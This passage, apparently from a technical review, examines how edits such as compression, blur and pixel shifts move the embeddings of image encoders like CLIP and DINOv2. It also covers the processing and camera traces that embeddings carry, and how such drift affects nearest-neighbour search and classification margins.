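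Larger models generally showed more drift in the CLIP family but less in DINOv2. Among the CLIP models, ViT-L/14 drifted more than ViT-B/16 under every edit, and RN50×64 drifted more than RN50 except in a few cases on Food101, including JPEG compression and defocus blur. In DINOv2, the giant model consistently drifted less than the large one. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference between the families to the training method.

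Three pairs of models are too few to establish this. The larger CLIP transformer also has smaller patches and a longer embedding, and Meta trained the large DINOv2 model to imitate the giant one instead of training it from scratch. Larger CLIP models might also spread all their embeddings farther apart, so their drift relative to that spread may not be higher.

### A study in which CLIP is always steadier

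*Evaluasi Invariansi Augmentasi pada CLIP dan DINOv2* (Nugrahaningsih, 2025) compared CLIP ViT-B/32 with DINOv2 ViT-B/14 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels wide. CLIP had the higher average cosine similarity under every edit.

The study reports an effect size for each edit, based on a test that ranks the differences between the two models image by image. For blur it was 0.866, and for colour jitter (random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) it was 0.139. With 1,000 images, 0.866 is the highest value this test can give, so CLIP was steadier on practically every blurred image. For colour jitter, the two models were nearly level. (The paper prints the same p-value for every edit, about 10⁻¹⁶⁴. An effect size of 0.139 implies a p-value of only about 0.00001, which is still significant.)

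This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found DINOv2 steadier under changes in brightness and contrast. The contradiction largely disappears after correcting for how widely each model spreads its embeddings. Nugrahaningsih reports average within-class variances of 0.00022 for CLIP and 0.00093 for DINOv2. These values are so small that they must be averages over the embedding's dimensions. Multiplying them by the number of dimensions gives total variances of 0.112 for CLIP (512 dimensions) and 0.712 for DINOv2 (768 dimensions).

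For embeddings of length 1, the total variance is roughly 1 minus the average cosine between different images. Two CIFAR-10 pictures of the same class therefore have an average cosine of about 0.89 in CLIP and 0.29 in DINOv2. Using these as the typical cosines between different images gives the relative drift:

| Edit | Cosine, CLIP | Cosine, DINOv2 | Relative drift, CLIP | Relative drift, DINOv2 |
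|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.992 | 0.971 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Colour jitter | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Random crop | 0.969 | 0.888 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.876 | 0.317 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

DINOv2 is now the steadier model in every row. The difference is largest for colour jitter, where CLIP's relative drift is twice DINOv2's, and almost vanishes for blur. CLIP's high cosine similarities mostly reflect how close together it places all pictures of a class. The calculation is rough because it starts from averages and covers only pictures of the same class, but changing only the measure reverses the study's conclusion.

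If DINOv2 spreads images more widely than CLIP, applying the same correction to Liu and colleagues' results increases DINOv2's advantage under JPEG compression and reduces CLIP's advantage under blur. Pictures of one CIFAR-10 class are about 2.5 times as far apart in DINOv2 as in CLIP, which is more than enough to give DINOv2 the advantage under blur too. Random photographs are far apart in CLIP as well, so for them the correction would at most make the two models roughly equal under blur.

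Two details of Nugrahaningsih's method are also reasons for caution about the raw cosines. The study normalised the colours for both models with the ImageNet constants, although CLIP has its own, which gave CLIP's red channel about 17% too much contrast. The paper doesn't state whether it blurred the pictures before or after enlarging them. DINOv2's fall to 0.317 suggests that the blur came first, because a filter 5 pixels wide would barely change a picture already smoothed by a sevenfold enlargement. On the original 32-pixel picture, the same filter mixes areas almost a sixth of the image wide.

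DINOv2's patch vectors seem to tolerate blur better. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared the patch vectors of 100 ImageNet photographs before and after blurring and downsampling, and found that they changed little despite heavy visible damage to the photographs. This may be because the whole-image vector is more sensitive than the patch vectors, or because the blur was weaker relative to image size.

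### Strength decides which edit comes first

A ranking of edits depends on the settings that researchers choose for each one. Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, applied nine alterations to 13,312 captioned web images and measured the drift in CLIP ViT-B/32. Noise moved the embeddings by far the most. Changes of brightness and contrast, horizontal flips and elastic distortion moved them least. Blur, colour jitter and random blocks of pixels came in between. (The paper is inconsistent about perspective changes, which it places both among the mildest alterations and among the more damaging ones.)

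Noise caused the most drift because the study added so much of it. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.88 of the full pixel scale, so even the weakest noise was more than four times as strong as the strongest that Liu and colleagues used (0.10). But the study changed brightness and contrast by at most 20% in either direction.

In the study, colour jitter moved CLIP's embeddings more than changes to brightness and contrast alone. Both edits used the same 20% limit for brightness and contrast, but colour jitter also changed saturation and hue. This suggests that CLIP is more sensitive to shifts in colour than to moderate changes in exposure.

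Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, published cosines for CLIP ViT-B/16 at five levels of severity. These are the averages for ImageNet, each comparing a clean photograph with its corrupted version:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
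| Motion blur | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Fog | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The four corruptions cause almost the same drift at level 1, but by level 5 noise causes far more than the others. The ranking also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, the mildest fog left a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the mildest JPEG compression.

These cosines are much lower than expected from the DivergenceRadius values that Liu and colleagues report. A cosine of 0.88 corresponds to a distance of 0.49, and a ball containing two points that far apart must have a radius of at least 0.24. For JPEG compression, they report a radius of 0.084 in CLIP ViT-L/14, and they found ViT-B/16, the model in the table, even more stable.

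Stronger compression explains part of the gap. In the standard ImageNet-C code, JPEG level 1 means quality 25, slightly below the minimum of 30 that Liu and colleagues used. Image size may explain more of it, because ImageNet-C corrupts pictures after cropping them to 224 pixels, while Liu and colleagues may have compressed the full-size photographs. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) provides some evidence that size can have such a large effect. It tested all of OpenAI's published CLIP encoders at JPEG qualities of 75, 50 and 25, and compression hurt their classification far less on STL-10's 96-pixel images than on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel ones.

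Another possible explanation is the labelling problem in Liu and colleagues' charts. If 0.084 is a cosine value and not a radius, the smallest cosine is about 0.83, close to the figures in the table. Every drift would then be several times larger than it appears.

Strong corruption also changes the distances between different images. *Mint* (2025) tested CLIP under 15 corruptions and found that embeddings move closer together, both within and between classes, as severity rises. In Nugrahaningsih's figures, blurring reduced the variance within a class by almost three quarters in CLIP. A blurred picture was then about twice as far from its own original as from another blurred picture of the same class. In DINOv2, it was only about 16% farther. Relative drift therefore depends on whether the images used for comparison are also edited, which matters for a collection that mixes sharp and blurred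 pictures.

### "Generally non-robust", and "first"

Liu and colleagues describe the six models as "generally non-robust" but set no threshold for robustness. For a rough sense of scale, drift can be compared with the distance between two different photographs, which is about 1.03 in CLIP based on Liang and colleagues' average cosine of 0.47. If the JPEG figure of 0.084 is a radius, the two most different JPEG versions of a picture are only 12% to 16% as far apart as two different photographs, which is modest for compression down to quality 30. If 0.084 is a cosine value, they are 56% as far apart, and the description "generally non-robust" is much easier to defend.

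Zhang and colleagues' cosines are more consistent with the harsher view, at least for images that are already small. By the same estimate of spread, the mildest JPEG compression in their test moves an embedding almost half as far as replacing the photograph with another would, and the strongest noise moves it 88% as far. But drift alone cannot show that a model is unfit for use, and Liu and colleagues also base their verdict on lost accuracy.

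Liu and colleagues' claim to "the first systematic study" is true only in a narrow sense. *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (2019) had already measured distances between the unit-length embeddings of images and their transformed versions. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) covered 18 transformations, twice as many as Liu and colleagues. It reported average cosine similarities of 0.79 for contrast, 0.77 for brightness and 0.29 for blur for a ResNet-50 with standard self-supervised training.

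Those earlier encoders were research models, much smaller than CLIP and DINOv2. But Dahal and colleagues and Nugrahaningsih had both measured drift in foundation models before Liu and colleagues' paper appeared in April 2026. That paper was new in combining six large models, a worst-case measure over a whole range of settings, and a link between drift and performance on later tasks.

### Shifts of a single pixel

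Embeddings also change when a picture shifts by one pixel, which is not an edit in the ordinary sense. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, resized photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224-pixel square and then moved the square by one pixel. This removes a row or column of pixels at one edge and adds a new one at the opposite edge, as if the camera had turned very slightly. To judge whether the embedding had changed appreciably, they checked whether the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class stayed the same.

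The nearest neighbour changed under at least one single-pixel shift for 43% of images in OpenCLIP and 38% in DINOv2. A random single-pixel shift changed it 18% of the time in OpenCLIP and 15% in DINOv2. When the square could move by up to nine pixels, the nearest neighbour changed under at least one shift for 78% of images in OpenCLIP and 73% in DINOv2.

This test is strict because the embeddings of pictures in the same class can lie close together, so a small drift may change which one is nearest. The percentages don't measure how far the embeddings moved, but they do show that the drift was not negligible compared with the gaps between neighbours. In a transformer, the grid of patches stays fixed when the picture shifts, so every patch receives slightly different pixels.

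The results also show that transformers are not always steadier than convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, had a change for 34% of images, fewer than either foundation model. The older ResNet-50 had a change for 54%, more than both foundation models.

Ordinary file handling can cause such shifts. With the usual central crop, trimming 27 pixels from one side of a photo 4,032 pixels wide moves the encoder's view by one pixel. Few people would notice the trim, which removes less than 1% of the width.

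### The encoders of 2025 and 2026

For newer models, the best available evidence comes from classification errors. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each encoder's whole-image embeddings and tested it on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. DINOv3 had the lowest error score at 19.6, followed by Meta's vision-language model PEcore at 22.7, DINOv2 at 24.1 and SigLIP 2 at 30.0. All four were between 87.3% and 89.3% accurate on clean images, so lower clean accuracy does not explain SigLIP 2's higher error on corrupted ones.

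DINOv3 may therefore drift the least of the four, although classification errors measure drift only indirectly. Training on images alone does not guarantee low error, since two other self-supervised encoders, Web-DINO and Franca, scored 31.2 and 40.0, both worse than SigLIP 2.

Nobody appears to have published comparable drift values for the whole-image embeddings of DINOv3, SigLIP 2, PEcore, C-RADIOv4 or Clipstral under JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* includes the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, but only in its rotation test. Results for CLIP and DINOv2 are a poor guide to their successors, which have different training data and objectives. Drift in the largest DINOv3 model would not reliably predict drift in the smaller versions either, because drift increased with model size in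 CLIP but decreased in DINOv2.

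## Why embeddings record how an image was processed

Drift measures how far an edit moves an embedding, but not in which direction. Suppose JPEG compression moves every photograph's embedding by 0.1. If each embedding moves in its own random direction, the compressed photographs stay mixed in with the others, but if they all move in the same direction, they form a group slightly to one side that a simple classifier can pick out. A processing trace is information in an embedding about how the image was compressed, resized or otherwise processed.

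A shared shift can be easy to detect even when it is much smaller than the distance between two photographs. In CLIP, two different photographs are typically about 1.03 apart, which corresponds to a total variance of about 0.53. If that variance is spread evenly over 512 dimensions, the standard deviation in any one direction is 0.032. If a shift separates the centres of two groups by 0.1, about a tenth of the distance between two photographs, each centre is about 1.6 standard deviations from the midpoint between them. For normally distributed values, a classifier that splits the groups at the midpoint is right 94% of the time.

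The same shift also pulls similarly processed images together. Say that a photograph has the embedding *a* at one JPEG setting and *a* + *t* at another, where *t* is the same for every photograph. (This ignores the rescaling to length 1.) For two photographs with the same setting, *t* cancels and the distance stays as it was. For two photographs with different settings,

$$\|a+t-b\|^2=\|a-b\|^2+2\,t\cdot(a-b)+\|t\|^2.$$

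The middle term is positive for some pairs and negative for others, so it averages out. The last term is always positive, so a mismatch in processing lowers the cosine similarity by ‖*t*‖²/2 on average. For a shift of 0.1, the reduction is 0.005, which matters only when the best candidates in a search have almost equal scores.

### Predicting the processing from the embedding

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of image processing in the embeddings of 47 encoders: 24 vision-language encoders, 12 self-supervised encoders, and 11 supervised encoders trained to classify labelled ImageNet pictures. They processed each picture in a randomly chosen way and computed its embedding. Then, without changing the encoder, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the embedding alone how the picture had been processed.

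| Processing | Choices | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | Fine detail unchanged, doubled or quadrupled | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Original size, half or double the width and height | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Four ways of computing the new pixels when resizing by up to 20% | 25% |

On ImageNet pictures, vision-language encoders could predict JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, but the best encoders were still well above chance. A vision-language version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy for all four kinds of processing, and many supervised ConvNeXts also did well. Self-supervised encoders were generally the weakest.

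The JPEG result is the most surprising because people can hardly see the differences. In the usual table for brightness, the rounding step for the finest pattern is 50 at quality 75 and 10 at quality 95, and both settings preserve most visible detail. The pictures were already JPEG files before the experiment, so the classifier had to recognise the latest compression on top of an earlier one. Some of the other edits, such as quadrupling the fine detail, are easy to see.

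Input size may explain part of the supervised ConvNeXts' high accuracy. They take images 384 pixels wide, while the other supervised encoders and all the self-supervised ones take 224, so resizing an image for a ConvNeXt removes less of the trace. Input size probably doesn't explain the vision-language family's advantage, since many of its encoders also take images 224 pixels wide.

### Five ways to process the same collection

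A trace that a classifier can read doesn't necessarily affect anything else. To find out whether it does, Ramos and colleagues used nearest-neighbour classification, which finds the labelled images whose embeddings are most similar to the test image's and takes their most common label. They used ten neighbours for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They then varied which labelled images shared the test image's processing:

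| Set-up | Labelled images of the correct class | Labelled images of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| All-same | Same processing as the test image | Same |
| All-diff | Different | Different |
| Pos-same | Same | Different |
| Neg-same | Different | Same |
| Uniform | Random | Random |

All-same is the baseline. All-diff is the usual robustness test, in which researchers edit the test images but not the labelled collection. In all-diff and uniform, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. In pos-same and neg-same, some encoders' accuracy changed significantly. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no significant difference. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised models, mainly ConvNeXts. Self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive.

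The shared shift explains why most of this effect doesn't appear in all-diff. Suppose a test image has the embedding *q* + *t*, where *t* is the shift, and two labelled images have the embeddings *a* (the correct class) and *b* (another class). In all-diff, neither labelled image has the shift, so it adds ‖*t*‖² to both squared distances from the test image, and this cancels when they are compared. Only a term that depends on *t*·(*a* − *b*) remains, and it favours the wrong image about as often as the right one. In neg-same, *b* also has the shift, so its distance from the test image stays the same while the squared distance to *a* grows by about ‖*t*‖². This gives every image of the wrong classes an advantage. In pos-same, the correct class has that advantage.

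In this example, which uses invented cosines, the test image shows a dog and the collection holds three dogs and three foxes. If a collection image was processed differently from the test image, their cosine is 0.05 lower. The classifier uses the three nearest neighbours, shown in bold.

| Labelled image | All-same | All-diff | Pos-same | Neg-same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | **0.82** | **0.77** | **0.82** | **0.77** |
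| Dog 2 | **0.79** | **0.74** | **0.79** | 0.74 |
| Dog 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | **0.76** | 0.71 |
| Fox 1 | **0.78** | **0.73** | 0.73 | **0.78** |
| Fox 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.75** |
| Fox 3 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Prediction | Dog | Dog | Dog | Fox |

All-diff lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. In neg-same, that penalty applies only to the dogs, and the classifier gets the answer wrong. The test image's embedding is identical in both cases, so you can't predict the error from its drift unless you also know how the rest of the collection was processed.

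A penalty of 0.05 requires a shared shift of about 0.32, which is large for mild compression. With a smaller shift, only candidates that already had close scores would change places. Ramos and colleagues give a real example from a vision-language ConvNeXt, one of the most affected encoders. Four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its class when all the images had the same JPEG setting, compared with eight in pos-same and two in neg-same.

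### Traces of the camera

Cameras also leave traces, through their lenses, sensors and built-in software. To study these traces, Ramos and colleagues collected FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files record the camera and its settings. They included at most ten pictures per photographer per month.

Predictions of the camera from these photographs are harder to interpret than predictions of JPEG quality, because people use different cameras for different subjects. In a blog post about *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, the researchers give the example of ISO speed, the sensor's sensitivity to light. If night photographs usually have high ISO values, a classifier could appear to detect the ISO setting when it only distinguishes night from day. They therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving only a thin border with almost no recognisable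 content.

Even from the border, encoders predicted camera properties well above chance. Every vision-language encoder picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance, and some passed 30%. No self-supervised encoder passed 30%, but self-supervised encoders were the best at predicting some other properties.

The difference between the families was much larger in the conference version of the study, where self-supervised encoders did little better than chance. In that version, cropping may have removed more of the uncovered border for some encoders than for others. For the revised version, the researchers resized and cropped the images in the same way for all encoders and covered the centre only after the crop. The claim that self-supervised encoders hardly record the camera is therefore weaker than it first appeared.

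The researchers also checked whether an uncovered photograph's nearest neighbours come from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). For a large CLIP transformer, 70.0% of the ten nearest neighbours matched the query's camera type, compared with 54.1% for the large DINOv2. If both types are equally common, chance would give 50%. With 50 neighbours, the figures were 67.6% for CLIP and 53.0% for DINOv2.

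Of the six encoders the researchers list, this CLIP model had the highest share of matches among the ten nearest neighbours, and a supervised transformer had the lowest, 53.1%. The other vision-language encoder, a SigLIP model, had 59.0%, and the self-supervised MoCo v3 had 58.3%. The CLIP model also takes images 336 pixels wide, against 224 for DINOv2, so it receives more fine detail. Because the pictures were uncovered, subject matter could have raised all these figures, but DINOv2's result suggests that it added only a few points.

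The second collection, PairCams, controls for subject matter. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They used one photograph of each pair as a query and searched for the other among photographs of other subjects, which were either all from the query's type of camera or all from the other type.

All 47 encoders found the matching photograph less often when the wrong photographs came from the query's type of camera. The drop was largest for vision-language encoders. One encoder was nearly perfect in the easier search but ranked the match first less than 85% of the time in the harder one. In the remaining cases, it ranked a photograph of a different subject, taken with the same type of camera as the query, above an almost identical picture taken with the other type.

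PairCams is more realistic than the JPEG experiment because nobody processed the pictures for the test. But it can't show which difference between the cameras matters. Nearly all the phones date from 2018 or later and the other cameras from 2004 to 2014, so the two groups differ in noise, colour, sharpness and compression, and some of these differences are visible.

### What the training views remove

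Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference between the families to augmentations, which are random changes made to images during training. CLIP's training used only random crops. DINOv2's training also randomly changed colours, turned some images grey and blurred others. DINOv2 had to give similar outputs for differently altered views of the same image, so information about colour or sharpness was often useless for matching those views.

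To test this explanation, the researchers trained a vision-language model (ViT-B/32) on about 15 million captioned photographs, with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur. They trained it both from scratch and from an existing model. In both cases, the augmentations made predictions of processing much less accurate and greatly reduced its influence on nearest-neighbour classification. They also reduced traces of the camera, but by less and not for every property.

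Because the experiment kept the data, architecture and training objective the same, it shows that augmentations can remove much of a trace. But released models also differ in data and architecture, so a lack of augmentations may not explain every difference between them. SigLIP is a clear exception, because it was trained without heavy augmentations but encodes less about JPEG compression than other vision-language encoders. Ramos and colleagues say they can't be certain of the cause, partly because companies keep their training data private.

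A follow-up by the same team measured the effect in a supervised model. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a standard set of augmentations and then added colour changes, greyscale and blur:

| Measure | Standard training | With added augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the JPEG setting | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Accuracy in predicting resizing | 63.4% | 53.1% |
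| Accuracy in predicting the camera's manufacturer | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Difference between pos-same and neg-same accuracy, JPEG | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Difference between pos-same and neg-same accuracy, resizing | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Difference between the two PairCams searches | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Accuracy in classifying ImageNet pictures | 78.2% | 77.3% |

The added augmentations roughly halved the interference and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but the processing traces remained easy to detect. A classifier still identified the JPEG setting almost twice as often as it would by chance.

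### Why training creates traces in the first place

Augmentations explain how training removes a trace. Stojnić and colleagues argue that models trained to recognise objects or match captions keep traces because they help with those tasks. Photographs of one subject often come from similar cameras and websites, so knowing how a picture was taken or saved makes its subject easier to guess. In LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

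For ImageNet, the researchers measured the association between an image's class and its JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value was 0.047 for the standard 1,000-class version and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. Models trained on the larger version consistently had stronger traces and more interference.

Both values are tiny, and part of each is noise. With no association, V would be about the square root of the ratio of classes to images, which is 0.028 for the standard collection and 0.039 for the larger one. Correcting for this doesn't change which collection has the higher value, but the collections differ in size and variety, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own.

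The stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, who assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They recompressed a chosen share of each class's images with that setting and the rest with random settings, then trained a ResNet-50 on the result. When all the settings were random, accuracy in predicting the JPEG setting from the embedding was close to chance, and lower than with a model trained on the original ImageNet. Both this accuracy and the difference between pos-same and neg-same rose as the share of images compressed with their class's setting increased.

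Strong associations between compression and class made the model worse at recognising ordinary pictures. Its accuracy improved on test images with the same artificial association, so it was using compression as a clue.

Models trained with the artificial JPEG association also became better at predicting resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the lens aperture, none of which the researchers had manipulated. This suggests that the models had learned to rely on fine pixel detail in general. Measurements inside the ResNets support this. The early layers of every ResNet held enough information to predict the processing. A model trained on the original ImageNet lost some of that information in the deeper layers, while a model trained with a strong JPEG association kept it through the final layer.

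Breaking the association may not be the only reason random settings worked so well. With random settings, the model was also trained on every class at many JPEG settings, which teaches it to ignore compression, much as augmentation does.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved at one high JPEG quality, and the embeddings still revealed the JPEG setting 29.9% of the time. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training pictures. But the result could also arise because training at a single JPEG quality does not teach a model to ignore differences in quality.

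Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million LAION images, with strong, natural and weak associations between an image's subject and its camera settings. They trained small models on each set using CLIP's method. Models trained on the strong association consistently showed more interference, and those trained on the weak one tended to show less, but the results for predicting the settings were less clear. This supports the same explanation for vision-language training, although the models and datasets are much smaller than those used for the released encoders.

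Self-supervised training uses no labels or captions, so associations between processing traces and an image's subject can't directly help it. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the traces instead help it match two views of one picture, since both come from the same file and share its compression history. This would explain why traces are weaker in DINOv2 than in CLIP but still present.

### Earlier evidence from stronger edits

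In *Substance or Style* (2023), Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues at Google had already trained small networks to tell from an embedding which of 30 alterations, if any, an ImageNet picture had undergone. The networks were 93% to 98% accurate across six encoders, including CLIP, compared with about 3% for random guessing. But the alterations were so strong that the researchers expected trained people to identify all of them. For example, they used a JPEG quality of 10 to 15, while the later study used 75 to 95.

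The results for SimCLR, a self-supervised method whose training includes colour changes and blur, show the limits of augmentation. The network often missed changes in hue, saturation and brightness when given SimCLR's embeddings, and it classified 45% of the pictures with a certain shift in hue as unaltered. But it recognised blur about as well as it did with other encoders' embeddings.

One reason is that SimCLR's training compares the outputs of a final layer that users normally discard. A linear classifier identified the alteration 88% of the time from the layer people keep and 72% of the time from the final layer, so discarding the final layer loses much of the invariance. DINOv2 may behave similarly, since its main loss also compares outputs computed from the class token, not the class token itself.

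Rashtchian and colleagues also found that recognising alterations didn't interfere with recognising objects. With CLIP's embeddings, a small network that learned both tasks classified 84.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84.6% for one that learned only to classify. These results don't necessarily conflict with the neg-same results, which came from nearest-neighbour search. That method compares whole embeddings, including the trace, while a trained network can learn to ignore the directions that hold it.

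### How encoders and people respond to contrast

If encoders had the same limits as human vision, edits that people can't see would hardly affect them. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 45 encoders with human vision in nine tests. They showed each encoder two images, such as a plain grey square and the same square with a faint striped pattern, and measured the angle between the embeddings. They then checked whether this angle grew in the same way as the pattern's visibility to people.

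Encoders tended to be less sensitive than people to very faint patterns on a plain background, and their responses to fine and coarse stripes were irregular. They also lost sensitivity faster than people as the images became darker.

Encoders resembled people most in contrast masking, which makes a pattern harder to see on top of a similar pattern. A score of 1 means the embedding's response rises exactly in step with how visible the pattern is to people. The best DINOv2 models scored 0.95 with a striped background and 0.98 with a noisy one. DINOv2 was also the closest to human vision overall. JPEG compression relies on masking to hide its errors, which are harder to see in busy texture, such as grass, than in a clear sky. An encoder with human-like masking should therefore respond less to JPEG errors in grass.

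Training augmentations don't seem to explain these similarities. Among models of the same size and design, OpenAI's CLIP scored 0.55 with the striped background, while a CLIP model trained on LAION scored 0.77, close to DINOv2's 0.79. Cai and colleagues say their method can show correlations but not causes.

Embeddings can have low sensitivity to faint patterns and still carry strong traces of nearly invisible compression. Cai and colleagues measured only the size of the change in the embedding, and a change too small to stand out in that measure can still reveal the processing if it has the same direction in every image. JPEG compression also affects the whole picture, while many of their test patterns covered only part of it.

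### Are the paired set-ups artificial?

A weakness of pos-same and neg-same is that Ramos and colleagues process the labelled collection according to the correct answer for each test image, which nobody would do in practice. When they assigned the processing at random, accuracy hardly fell. They acknowledge that the two set-ups are extreme and describe uniform as more realistic, but argue that such cases can still arise for a particular image, even if they are rare on average.

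This is a reasonable defence of a diagnostic test, but it is not evidence that such cases are common. One such case would be a smartphone photograph whose only match in an archive came from an old camera, when most of the archive's other pictures came from phones. PairCams shows that the errors occur in such cases even without artificial processing, although its collections are more one-sided than most archives. Subject and processing are also associated in real collections such as ImageNet and LAION, though only weakly in ImageNet.

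Medical images provide the best evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Hospitals stain and scan tissue samples differently, and some treat more patients with certain cancers than others. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten encoders and found that in all except Virchow2, the medical centre a tissue image came from influenced its 200 nearest neighbours more strongly than the type of cancer did. *HERO* (2026), which presents a newer encoder for tissue images, describes the problem as current and warns that any model built on such embeddings inherits it. However, differences in staining are often visible, so these results don't show that mild JPEG compression would have as large an effect.

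## When drift changes the answer

Drift changes the result of a search or classification only if a different candidate scores highest. That depends on how far and in which direction the embedding moves, and on the margin, the gap in score between the best candidate and the next best.

### How much drift a margin allows

Suppose an image has the embedding *q* and the two best candidates have the embeddings *a* and *b*. The candidates may be stored images or, in zero-shot classification, the texts for two classes. Candidate *a* leads by *q*·*a* − *q*·*b*, which equals *q*·(*a* − *b*). If an edit moves the query by δ, the new margin is

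$$(q+\delta)\cdot(a-b)=q\cdot(a-b)+\delta\cdot(a-b).$$

The most harmful movement runs parallel to the line from *a* to *b* and lowers the margin by ‖δ‖‖*a* − *b*‖. No other movement of the same length lowers it more, so *a* always stays ahead if

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{q\cdot a-q\cdot b}{\|a-b\|}.$$

For example, let *q*·*a* = 0.80, *q*·*b* = 0.74 and *a*·*b* = 0.70. The margin is 0.06, and the distance between the candidates is √(2 − 1.4) = 0.775, so any drift below about 0.077 is safe. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 between the image and its edited version. Even an edit that leaves a cosine similarity of 0.99 moves the query by √(2 − 1.98) = 0.141, almost twice the safe distance.

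The safe drift depends as much on the distance between the candidates as on the margin. With a margin of 0.02, the safe drift is 0.026 if *a*·*b* is 0.70, but 0.063 if *a*·*b* is 0.95. Drift changes the scores of two nearly identical candidates by similar amounts, so reversing their order takes more drift than it would for less similar candidates with the same margin.

The same condition applies to a linear classifier, with the weights for the two classes in place of *a* and *b*. The condition becomes much stricter if the stored images have drifted too, because each candidate's score can change by up to the size of that candidate's drift. If all three embeddings move by the same amount, the limit in the example falls to 0.06/(0.775 + 2), or about 0.022.

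### Why direction matters more than distance

A drift above the limit can change the order, but it doesn't make a change likely. In the example with a drift of 0.141, the order changes only if the query moves in a direction within about 57 degrees of the line from *a* to *b*. Almost a quarter of all directions qualify in three dimensions, but practically none do in the 768 dimensions of a CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding. There, a random movement of 0.141 typically has a component of only 0.141/√768 = 0.005 along any given line. A change of order requires a component of 0.077 along the line from *a* to *b*, about 15 times as much.

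Real embeddings don't use all their dimensions equally, which makes random drift more likely to change the answer than if they did. If a random drift of 0.141 were confined to ten dimensions that also contained the line from *a* to *b*, it would reverse the order about 4% of the time.

A systematic shift is more dangerous because it reduces many margins by a similar amount at once. This happens when an edit moves every photograph's embedding in a similar direction, as compression and resizing partly do. Suppose that blur shifts all embeddings by 0.141 and that the cosine between this shift and the line from *a* to *b* is 0.3. For every blurred photograph, *a*'s lead over *b* then falls by about 0.033. Photographs where *a* had a lead smaller than that all change to *b*, so the errors are concentrated in one class instead of spread across several.

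### What edits cost in accuracy and depth

Liu and colleagues measured how much their nine edits reduce performance. They tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on zero-shot classification, and the giant DINOv2 model on linear classification and indoor depth estimation. Accuracies are percentages, and the depth column gives the root-mean-square error in metres, so higher is worse in that column.

| Edit | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear | Food101, zero-shot | Food101, linear | Depth error |
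|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 0.35 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.2 | 0.37 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 90.8 | 0.36 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 0.35 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 | 0.39 |
| Elastic distortion | 63.5 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 0.38 |
| Fog | 66.0 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 0.38 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 0.47 |
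| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 89.7 | 0.37 |
| Frosted glass | 59.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 0.38 |

(The paper's text disagrees with its own tables in two places. It puts the loss from frost for the linear Food101 classifier at 3.3 points, where the table has 9.1. It also links defocus blur to the largest ImageNet loss for both models, but for CLIP frosted glass costs more.)

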